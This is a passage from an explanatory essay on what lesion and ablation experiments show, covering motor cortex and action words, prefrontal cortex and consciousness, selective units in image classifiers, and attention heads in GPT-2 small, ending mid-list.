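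A parallel dispute concerns mirror neurons, which researchers first found in monkeys in the 1990s. They fire both when a monkey performs an action, such as grasping a peanut, and when it sees someone else perform it. Some researchers concluded that we understand other people's actions by covertly imitating them in our own motor system. Testing this idea requires lesions or stimulation, as Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013) point out in *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*. In eight experiments, *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* found that people born with missing or severely shortened arms could recognize, predict and remember arm actions they couldn't imitate. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza partly revised this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023).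 When they reduced the actions to a few moving points of light, people born without arms were worse at recognizing arm actions than leg actions. Imitation may therefore help when an action is hard to see, even if recognition doesn't normally consist of imitation. People who can't imitate an action may also develop unusually good visual recognition of it, which might explain the earlier results.

### Whether meaning comes in degrees

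Defenders of the embodied theory can reply that critics expect lesions to impair understanding more than the theory predicts. A word's meaning may have many parts. Someone who understands "kick" knows that it is an action, that it involves a foot, that it can hurt, and roughly how the leg moves. If only the last of these depends on motor cortex, a patient with damage there would lose part of the meaning but could still define the word and use it correctly. In a review of distributed networks for words, Pulvermüller (2005) argues that the networks for different words can involve a given area to different degrees, so damage to that area can affect some kinds of words more than others without destroying any of them.

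Mahon and Caramazza agree that motor information enriches an abstract concept when someone uses it, and that losing the information would leave the concept poorer. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether this enrichment is part of the meaning or something people add to it. An ablation cannot settle that, but it could show whether the enrichment depends on motor cortex, provided the experimenter measures how people understand a word and not just whether they do.

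Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2024) tried this in *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex*. Participants read a description of an action and chose between a concrete interpretation and an abstract one. For "scoring a goal in soccer", the options might be kicking a ball into a net and getting ahead on the scoreboard. If motor cortex supplies the physical details, inhibiting the hand area should lead people to choose the abstract interpretation of hand actions more often. The researchers made the hand area less excitable by applying slow repeated pulses, but people's choices did not change.

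Alternatively, the pulses may have targeted the wrong area. *tDCS to premotor cortex changes action verb understanding* argues that readers may prepare for an action instead of reliving it, which would involve premotor cortex, the area in front of primary motor cortex that helps plan movements. Keeping the whole motor system busy would avoid this problem. In *Action and abstraction* (2026), Solana and colleagues report eight experiments in which 880 people in total drummed with their hands or feet and chose between similar interpretations.

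In the first experiment, participants drummed for 15 seconds between reading the description and seeing the interpretations. As predicted, those who drummed with their hands chose the abstract interpretation for 52 percent of hand actions and 44 percent of foot actions. Those who drummed with their feet chose it for 25 percent of hand actions and 34 percent of foot actions. But in the second and third experiments, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the effect reversed, and people chose the concrete interpretation more often for actions that matched the limbs they were moving. The researchers had expected the delay to matter but had not predicted how.

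The first four experiments, which weren't preregistered, all found significant effects. The next four were preregistered, and none found a significant effect. Solana and colleagues suggest that the real effect is small. If so, each experiment had only about a 42 percent chance of detecting it, and mixed results are unsurprising. When they pooled all eight experiments, the effect was significant at both delays, though clearer at the short one. They describe this analysis as exploratory and its conclusions as preliminary.

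That caution is appropriate because the pooled data include the experiments that first suggested the reversal. The difference between matching and nonmatching actions was about 20 percentage points in the two short-delay experiments that weren't preregistered, but 6 points and not significant in the preregistered one.

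## Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception

Neuroscientists disagree about conscious perception much as they disagree about action words. When people consciously see something, their prefrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes in front of the motor areas) is often more active than when they don't notice the same thing. Some neuroscientists think this activity helps make the experience conscious. Others attribute it to what people do with the experience, such as thinking about it and telling the experimenter.

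### More than a correlation

Researchers on both sides say they are looking for the "neural correlates of consciousness", but a neural correlate of an experience is usually defined as the smallest set of neural events sufficient for it, which requires more than correlation. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, explains the difference with a watch that reads five o'clock when the pub opens. The two are correlated, but turning the watch forward doesn't open the pub early. The word "correlate" has survived partly because people who think experiences are brain states and people who think they are something separate can both use it.

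Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, requires a neural correlate to be a system that is sufficient for an experience and has no smaller part that is also sufficient. Without the second condition, the whole brain would be a correlate of every experience. He doesn't require a correlate to be necessary, since another system might produce the same experience. Redundancy complicates the definition because if many cells carry the same content, each small group of them could count as a separate correlate. He suggests treating the cells as one correlate as long as they are always active together.

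A state is "sufficient" here if the experience occurs whenever the system is in that state. Whether a state counts as sufficient depends on which cases we consider. In everyday vision, activity in the retina matches what people see fairly well, so it might count. Component C of the toy network would also count if we consider only normal trials, because the output is 1 whenever C is 1 on those trials.

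Unusual cases can separate these candidates. In binocular rivalry, researchers show a different picture to each eye, and people see the two pictures alternately, although neither changes. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report which pattern they saw. Many neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) kept responding to the pattern that the monkey apparently did not see. In the inferior temporal cortex, farther along the visual pathway, almost all the relevant neurons followed the monkey's reports. Stimulation can separate candidates that unusual pictures cannot. It also rules out C, because forcing C on does not affect the output.

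### Before and after the experience

The most common method is to present the same faint or brief stimulus many times and compare the trials on which people see it with the trials on which they don't. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (2012), argue that this comparison finds the true correlate but also prerequisites, which help determine whether the experience occurs, and consequences, which occur because it did. De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack drew the same distinction in *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (2012).

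Brain rhythms are an example of a prerequisite. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex sometimes makes people see a flash. Whether they see it depends partly on the phase of a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second just before the pulse, and the chance of seeing it differs by 15 percent between opposite phases. The rhythm at that point can't be part of seeing the flash, because the pulse that causes the flash hasn't happened yet.

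As an example of a consequence of conscious perception, Aru and colleagues describe neurons in the medial temporal lobe that fire when a patient reports recognizing a picture and stay silent when the patient doesn't. Researchers can tell from the firing alone whether the patient saw the picture. But people who lose this part of the brain still have experiences and only fail to remember them, so the neurons probably help store the experience. The lesions show that people can see without these neurons, though the neurons may still have contributed to seeing before the damage.

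### A face area in a dish

Imaging, lesions and stimulation all link the fusiform face area to seeing faces. During binocular rivalry, it becomes more active when people see a face. Damage to it can leave people unable to recognize faces while most of their vision stays normal. In patients with electrodes implanted before epilepsy surgery, a current through the area disrupts their perception of faces and little else. *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back?* (Boly, Massimini and colleagues, 2017) notes that faces activate large areas on both sides of the brain, but only stimulation of the right fusiform face area disrupted face perception. The lesion evidence is less direct, because people who can't tell whose face they are looking at can usually still see that it is a face.

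Hardly anyone thinks the face area is sufficient for seeing a face. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, point out that nobody expects a piece of it to have face experiences if we put it in a petri dish and run a current through it. The brain can also represent things without the person being aware of them, so activity in the face area doesn't seem to be enough even in a living person.

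Chalmers and Ned Block respond with a distinction Sydney Shoemaker drew for mental states defined by what they do. If pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that makes people wince, its *core realizer* might be the firing of certain neurons. Its *total realizer* would also include the connections through which that firing leads to wincing. Similarly, the total correlate of seeing a face guarantees the experience and includes much of a working brain. The core correlate is only the part that distinguishes seeing a face from seeing something else, and the face area is a good candidate.

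This describes what researchers look for better than the official definition does, but it gives up the claim that the core is sufficient. Klein and colleagues also find the role of the rest of the brain unclear. If the rest only switches the core on, a current through the face area in the dish should produce the experience just as well, which Block denies. If it works together with the core, as oxygen and the striking of a match together make fire, it contributes just as much to the experience. Mckilliam objects that calling the rest of the brain an "enabling condition" hides the question researchers now disagree about most, which is what turns an unconscious representation of a face into a conscious one.

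### Looking for differences

Klein and colleagues propose that researchers look for *difference-makers* instead. Brain activity makes a difference to an experience if changing the activity, while holding everything else relevant fixed, would change the experience. Such claims always involve a contrast. For example, the face area might make the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house in someone who is awake and has an otherwise intact brain. Geneticists already think this way when they name fruit fly genes after eye colors, since nobody expects such a gene to produce an eye without the rest of the fly.

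Mckilliam also distinguishes kinds of difference-makers to make sense of V1. A radio's power switch determines whether there is any sound, while its tuning dial determines which station plays. People with damage to V1 say they see nothing in part of their visual field, though their brains still register some of what is there. But in binocular rivalry, when each eye is shown a different image, most V1 neurons respond to the images shown rather than to which one the person sees. This makes it hard to decide whether V1 belongs to a smallest sufficient set. If V1 works like a power switch, it can determine whether areas such as the face area affect visual experience without determining what the person sees.

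Looking for differences also allows for experiences that may depend on a combination of factors. Someone might feel suffocating paranoia only when they both believe the police are at the door and have smoked marijuana. Klein and colleagues compare the traditional view to Lite-Brite, a toy with a lit board in which each colored peg shows its color whatever the other pegs do. Experiments that look for one area per experience could miss the effects of combinations.

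### Patients with prefrontal damage

Boly and colleagues argue that the contents of experience depend on a "hot zone" in the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes, and that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness. They cite Patient A, who toured a neurological institute after a surgeon had removed large parts of both his frontal lobes. His party included two distinguished neurologists, but nobody noticed anything unusual for more than an hour. They also cite a man who fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He went on to marry, work and raise two children, and never complained of problems with perception.

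Damage farther back, by contrast, can remove particular contents of experience, such as color. Boly and colleagues also cite a study of people who were still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury. Of these, 98 percent had damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two hemispheres. Frontal damage did not predict who would recover. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because damage to those fibers may reflect a violent injury that tore connections throughout the brain.

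Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau defended the prefrontal view in a companion article, replying that photographs of Patient A's brain show large parts of the right prefrontal cortex still in place. The surgeons in another famous case estimated that they had removed only about a third of the frontal lobes. Knight had examined patients who had lost nearly all of the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, and they often seemed unaware of the world around them. Such patients rarely appear in published studies because they can't take part in formal tests.

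But a patient who doesn't respond may still be conscious. Boly and colleagues describe people with damage nearer the middle of the frontal lobes who followed the examiner with their eyes but obeyed no commands. Those who recovered typically said they had been conscious but lacked the motivation to respond. The behavior of Knight's patients doesn't settle what they experienced, and neither do these reports, which come from people with damage in a different place.

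Odegaard and colleagues think milder damage is more informative if researchers measure the right thing. In one study, people with prefrontal lesions could still judge what they saw, but their confidence was up to 50 percent less useful as a guide to whether they were right. Their confidence about memories was unaffected, so they had not become worse at judging themselves in general. Magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex had a similar effect. In another study, people with frontal damage needed a slightly longer or clearer view of a briefly flashed stimulus to report seeing it. Boly and colleagues accept this last result but think the frontal areas only adjust activity farther back in the brain, since the patients still saw the stimulus.

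The two sides agree that prefrontal damage can affect confidence, but disagree about what that implies for experience. Odegaard and colleagues suggest that seeing something consciously requires at least a minimal sense that it is there, though they don't equate confidence with consciousness. If so, a large enough loss of confidence would be a loss of experience, but a person whose confidence is only unreliable might see exactly what everyone else sees.

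Boly and colleagues' clearest contrast between the front and back of the cortex comes from electrical stimulation. Stimulating the back of the cortex produces flashes, sensations of touch and visual motion, while stimulating most of the frontal cortex produces no specific change in experience. Exceptions include a few complex hallucinations, and feelings of determination and intrusive thoughts from stimulating the cingulate cortex. Odegaard and colleagues note that prefrontal neurons often respond to mixtures of features and that neurons carrying the same information are widely scattered. A small current might therefore produce noise instead of a recognizable image, even if the area contributed to vision. This scattering, along with compensation by other areas, could also explain why small lesions have little effect.

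### Experiments without report

Prefrontal activity could also come from preparing an answer, so some researchers ran experiments that didn't require one. In a binocular rivalry experiment, they used eye movements to work out which image each person was seeing. Frontal activity that had accompanied each switch between images when people pressed buttons was largely absent when they only watched. In other experiments, people saw shapes that were sometimes relevant to their task. A late brain wave called the P3 appeared only when the shapes were relevant, while activity in the back of the brain accompanied seeing them in both cases.

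Dreaming also happens without a task. Researchers woke sleepers and asked whether they had been dreaming and about what. In one type of sleep, activity in the back of the cortex before waking predicted with 85 percent accuracy whether they had been dreaming. In another type, it predicted whether the dream contained things like faces or movement, while activity in the front did not. The sleepers still had to report their dreams, but they did so after the activity the researchers analyzed.

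Odegaard and colleagues reply that fMRI is not very sensitive to scattered prefrontal signals. Electrodes in the human brain have recorded prefrontal activity related to awareness without any report, though it was subtle. Boly and colleagues cite the same experiment in support of their own view, because the task strongly affected the frontal response. In monkeys that judged one feature of a stimulus, prefrontal neurons carried almost as much information about another feature that the animals did not have to report. This makes it unlikely that all prefrontal activity is preparation for a report, but researchers could be decoding information that does not contribute to what the monkey sees.

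Other critics object that these experiments remove too few of the consequences of experience. A person who presses no button may still notice that the image has changed, wonder about it and remember it. The medial temporal neurons that Aru and colleagues describe would presumably fire as usual. Prefrontal activity that remains when nobody has to report might therefore come from such thoughts. If the activity disappears, the method might have missed it, or the prefrontal cortex might contribute only to some kinds of perception. *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* (2024) suggests that people may need the prefrontal cortex to perceive complex or ambiguous images but not simple, clear ones.

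### Testing two theories together

Supporters of two rival theories agreed in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, through a network in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important. In this theory, each broadcast starts with a burst of activity called "ignition". According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole. Supporters of this second theory locate that network mainly in the back of the cortex.

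In the experiment, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, studied 256 people with fMRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head, or electrodes in the brain. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented letters for between half a second and one and a half seconds. In each block they looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so letters were irrelevant in that block. The direction in which a face or object was turned never mattered. The electrodes gave these results:

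| Information | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Face or object (chance is 50 percent) | Over 95 percent correct, for about as long as the picture was visible | About 70 percent correct, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds |
| Direction of a face (chance is 33 percent) | About 95 percent correct | No better than chance |
| Which object | Present and sustained | Not detected |

The prefrontal cortex thus carried information about a picture's category even when the category didn't matter to the task, as workspace theory predicts. But participants also saw which way a face was turned, and there was no good evidence that the prefrontal cortex carried that information. Decoding the direction from magnetic recordings was 35 percent accurate, slightly better than chance, but the recordings may have picked up signals from farther back in the brain.

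Workspace theory also predicts a second ignition when a picture disappears, because the person then becomes conscious of a blank screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the analysis could detect it. Integrated information theory predicts that areas in the back of the cortex stay synchronized for as long as an experience lasts, but the researchers found only brief synchronization.

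These results count against the idea that the prefrontal cortex holds everything a person is conscious of, but not against the idea that it makes content held elsewhere conscious, as some higher-order theories propose. Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious when the brain also represents that perception. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that the most important lesson is about the measurements and not the theories, partly because different theories can make the same prediction about a brain area.

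Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment did not compare seeing with failing to see. It also involved no interventions. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the cortex did not help a classifier identify what people saw, but both theories predict this, since a workspace broadcasts information without adding to it. We would expect the same result if the prefrontal cortex held a copy of the information that the brain did not use. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a follow-up in mice and non-human primates, in which recording from single neurons and silencing whole areas are much easier.

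### Starter motors and turbochargers

Mckilliam thinks the two sides are wrong to argue about whether the prefrontal cortex is *necessary*, because a component can be part of a mechanism without being necessary to it. In a car, the starter motor is only an upstream cause of the wheels turning, because once the engine is running, pressing the accelerator has no effect on the starter motor. The tachometer, which shows the engine's speed, is only a downstream effect, because moving its needle does not affect the engine.

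The exhaust drives a car's turbocharger, which feeds compressed air back to the engine. Pressing the accelerator makes the turbocharger work harder, and disabling it reduces the car's power, so it passes Craver's mutual manipulability test. Many cars run well without a turbocharger, but Mckilliam argues that in a car that has one, it is part of the mechanism, and a model that includes it better predicts what happens when the driver accelerates.

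He draws the same conclusion about the prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with sensory areas in both directions. Lesions there can leave people unable to pursue goals, and applying a drug to the prefrontal cortex of rats can wake them from anesthesia. Conversely, anesthetics, psilocybin and becoming aware that one is dreaming change prefrontal activity. People might therefore be able to have experiences without a prefrontal cortex, while in people who have one, it is part of how consciousness works.

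The general point is right, and it follows from separating the claim about the system from the claim about the task. Patient A's case shows at most that someone can be conscious without much of the prefrontal cortex. It doesn't show what that region does in people who have all of it, just as we can't learn what a turbocharger does in one car by studying another car that lacks one.

The argument that the prefrontal cortex actually resembles a turbocharger is less convincing. Anesthetics and psilocybin reach the prefrontal cortex directly, so they don't show that changing a person's state of consciousness changes prefrontal activity. The lesion evidence depends on how Mckilliam defines the task. He applies the argument mainly to overall states of consciousness, which he defines partly by abilities such as directing attention and planning. If planning is part of the task, the prefrontal cortex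 is very likely part of the mechanism, but Boly and colleagues asked about experience.

Passing the test in both directions may not be enough either. In many cars, the engine drives the air-conditioning compressor with a belt. Pressing the accelerator makes the compressor turn faster, and jamming the compressor puts a load on the engine. The compressor is inside the car and passes the test in both directions, but it does not help turn the wheels. Prefrontal cortex could likewise affect experience, for example by shifting attention, without being part of having it. Mckilliam calls the test a fallible guide and recommends also considering how specific and systematic a component's effects are.

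He also counts the turbocharger as part of the mechanism at low engine speeds, when it contributes almost nothing. That is reasonable when explaining how the car is built, but not when explaining what is turning the wheels at that moment. Similarly, the prefrontal cortex could be part of the machinery of consciousness without contributing to a particular experience, such as a quick glance at a familiar face.

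Klein and colleagues are less concerned with separating constituents from causes. An obvious objection is that a banana in good light then counts as a difference-maker for the experience of yellow. They could restrict the search to constituents, but they prefer to count the banana as a difference-maker and call it uninformative, because many changes to it don't affect the color a person sees, and the same banana looks different in different light. The prefrontal cortex would then be of interest for whatever differences it makes. The best-supported one in perception so far is its effect on how well people's confidence tracks what they see. Researchers could keep studying that effect without first agreeing on whether confidence is part of the experience.

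## Class-selective units in image classifiers

Researchers can record all of an artificial network's activity as it processes a picture, set any component to zero, run the same picture again, and then restore the component exactly. Neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of the neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and they can't remove a neuron and put it back. Ablating a network component also doesn't injure neighboring components, and the network can't relearn the task unless someone trains it again.

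An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and scores each possible label, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". It computes the scores using many layers of filters. Each filter measures how well every patch of the picture matches some pattern, such as a texture in an early layer or a dog's head in a later one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" to mean a part of a network that can have a meaning of its own. The simplest examples are a single neuron and the output of one filter.

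Some units respond much more to one class of picture than to others, as face cells in the brain do to faces. In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) adapted the brain-scanning test that neuroscientists use to locate the fusiform face area, and found units selective for faces, bodies, places and words. A face-selective unit may not help the network recognize faces, however. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that whether a unit is selective is a different question from whether it contributes causally, and that the same applies to face cells.

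### Selective units that hardly mattered

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption with a measure adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

A unit's class selectivity is (a − b) / (a + b), where a is its average activity for the class it responds to most and b is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for airplanes and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The measure is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 if it responds to only one.

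They studied three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's errors on new pictures increased.

In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, and that such units might harm performance.

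They acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features, such as fur or wheels, that several classes share. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit with an activity of 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else would detect animals perfectly, but its class selectivity would be only 0.29, because whichever animal class is compared with the other nine, five of those nine also activate the unit.

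### What an average hides

Average accuracy can also hide serious damage. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 100 equally common classes and is right 80 percent of the time on each. If removing a unit makes it fail on every picture of a bedroom and changes nothing else, its average accuracy falls only from 80 to 79.2 percent. Losing the ability to recognize one class can lower the average by at most one percentage point in this example, and by at most a tenth of a point with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

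Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found such damage in real networks. One was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

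Picking out the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of units, which did less damage to the worst-affected class. Selectivity predicted the damage to that class, although it was a poor guide to overall accuracy. They also fitted a simple model to the units of three networks to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. On two other networks, the model picked the right class about 38 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent for a random guess.

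Averaging doesn't explain all of Morcos and colleagues' results, though. Two of their datasets had only ten classes, so losing one class could lower overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Redundancy is a more likely explanation for those datasets. The last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks had 512 units each, or about 51 per class, so many units may have served the same function.

The two measures apply to different tasks, so neither is correct in general. The bed unit contributes a lot to recognizing bedrooms but very little to sorting places as a whole. Similarly, damage to the fusiform face area can leave people unable to recognize faces, but the problem might hardly show up on a broad test of vision.

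### Removing units in sets

If several units can do the same job, researchers have to remove them together. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in VGG-16, a larger network that they also studied on the 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places. Removing the top four, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64 percent. They then tried removing larger sets.

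| Units in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance is 50 percent) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 percent | 53.3 percent |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5 percent | 52.6 percent |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 percent | 2.1 percent |

The 20 units are close to necessary for recognizing ski resorts and, with the other layers intact, close to sufficient. The researchers chose them using training pictures and tested them on new ones, so chance doesn't explain the result. They found the same pattern across all 365 classes.

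Accuracy near 50 percent could mean either that the network can't tell ski resorts from other places or that it has almost stopped using the "ski resort" label. Checking whether pictures of ski resorts still get higher "ski resort" scores than other pictures would distinguish the two. Silencing LIP raised a similar question, because it biased monkeys against one target without clearly making them worse at judging motion.

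Bau and colleagues chose these units for their importance and then found that they were interpretable. To test whether interpretable units are important, researchers have to choose units by what they respond to and then remove them. The team did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. They picked the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees, and removing them reduced the tree-covered area by 53.3 percent across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the walls that trees had hidden appeared. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

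The units in the generator can't be responding to trees in the picture, because they are active before the picture exists. The ablation also shows that they normally help produce trees, which forcing them on would not show. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute too.

Ranking units by their individual effects can miss redundant ones, but testing every combination is impossible, since 512 units have more than 10^154. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ask which units were probably intact, given that the network performed well, rather than how well it performs without certain units. They weight each combination of intact and removed units by the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy with that combination. A unit is important if its probability of being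 intact, across the weighted combinations, is far from 50%.

Suppose the network is right 95 percent of the time if at least one of units A and B is intact and 50 percent of the time if neither is, while unit C has no effect. The odds of a correct answer are 19 for each of the three combinations in which A or B is intact and 1 for the combination in which neither is, for a total of 58. Combinations with A intact account for 38 of the 58, or 66 percent, while those with C intact account for exactly half. On Nam and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, A and B each have an importance of 0.07, C has 0, and a unit without a backup would have 0.71. The method can therefore distinguish a redundant unit from an unused one, but anyone who looked only at single scores could still dismiss A and B as unimportant.

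Nam and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts features of 350 animals, not on an image classifier. The correlation between a unit's importance and its activity was 0.66, but many very active units had little importance. They also propose an approximation for larger networks, where testing every combination would take too long.

### Training a network without selective units

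Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't show whether a network *needs* selective units, because it removes them from a network that developed with them. They instead changed what the network learned. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its classification error. They added a second term, so that training reduced this quantity:

classification error − α × average selectivity

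A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. Neither applies to the final layer, which has to be selective because it gives the answer.

In a ResNet18 trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary network, and it fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy more, and at the strongest setting the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25 percent.

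The networks' selectivity might have been spread over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations, and the ones they found were also less selective than those in ordinary networks.

These results show that classifying pictures well doesn't require highly class-selective units. They don't show that AlexNet's bed unit was unused. A network that never had such a unit may have learned another way to recognize bedrooms, just as people who go blind later in life can read Braille without the occipital activity that seems to help some people who have been blind from an early age. The low-selectivity networks may also have contained good detectors of shared features, like the animal detector with a selectivity of 0.29. Bau and colleagues found that the most interpretable units were important to many classes.

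### Units and human face areas

More recently, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, compared the brain with networks that learned from unlabeled pictures. The networks still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and removing each group impaired a different kind of recognition.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, tested 35 models and found category-selective units in every trained network but not in untrained ones. They compared how these units and nine human brain regions responded to 515 pictures. The overall responses of a region in different people had a median correlation of 0.71, while the median for the models was 0.56. For example, the human face area responds about as strongly to animal faces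 as to human ones, but the networks' face units did not.

Ablations showed that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain regions' responses. This is evidence against using a face unit as a model of the face area, but a unit could help the network recognize faces and still respond differently from the brain.

### The dispute over single neurons

Another reason many researchers stopped studying single neurons is that neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are not natural units for people to understand. According to a popular theory called superposition, networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have more concepts than neurons.

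In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this theory. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. It also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. When he adds later improvements to the architecture but keeps the network's size and training pictures the same, he finds 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

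He extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of one with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Many researchers had trained a second network to break a language model's activity down into clearer features because neurons seemed hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the model's own neurons are as sparse as such features, with relatively few mattering at any moment.

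Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines "one job" too loosely. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries people may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. The loose definition matters because a vague enough description can cover almost any set of pictures. "Pointed shapes" is a better description because it predicts responses to new pictures. For example, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a Doberman's face.

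Such predictions test what activates a neuron, but not how the network uses that activity. If the network uses this neuron to detect points, removing the neuron should impair recognition of foxes more than of Dobermans.

Some of the new work includes ablations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also describes neurons in language models as sparse. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of activations raised a model's average error by only 2.9 percent. But this is an average over many kinds of text, so a large loss on a rare kind could go unnoticed, just as the damage to AlexNet's recognition of bedrooms did not show in its overall accuracy.

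A unit's interpretability is some evidence that it contributes to the network's output, partly because of how training works. Training adjusts the connections into a unit only when doing so would change the output. If nothing used the unit's activity, training would not adjust it to detect waterfalls. A clear waterfall detector has therefore probably contributed to the output at some point. It may have become redundant since, or it may respond to waterfalls only because the units that feed it do. This inference is weaker for brains, because neurons that often fire together can strengthen their connections whether or not this helps with a task.

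Knowing what a unit responds to also helps researchers choose what to measure. Someone who removed the bed unit without knowing what it responded to would see overall accuracy fall by 0.2 points and might well move on to the next unit.

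## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

Removing one unit from an image classifier can have little effect because other units already do the same job. In language models, removing one component can also make others contribute more. In the best-studied case, a small model completes a sentence with a person's name, and researchers know which attention heads normally supply the name and which supply it when those heads are removed.

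A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. At each position, an attention head does three things:

1. It gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights add up to 1.
2. It collects information from the lists at those positions, in proportion to the weights.
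3. It adds the result to the list at its own position, where later layers can use it.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every layer also contains neurons that process each position separately and add their results to the same stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the list at the final position and converts it into a score for every possible next token. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

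### Naming the right person

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average margin was 3.56, and a margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

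The researchers traced the answer backward from the output, and found a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads give most of their weight to the first "John". They add to the stream that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before. Other heads supply the same information by a less direct route.
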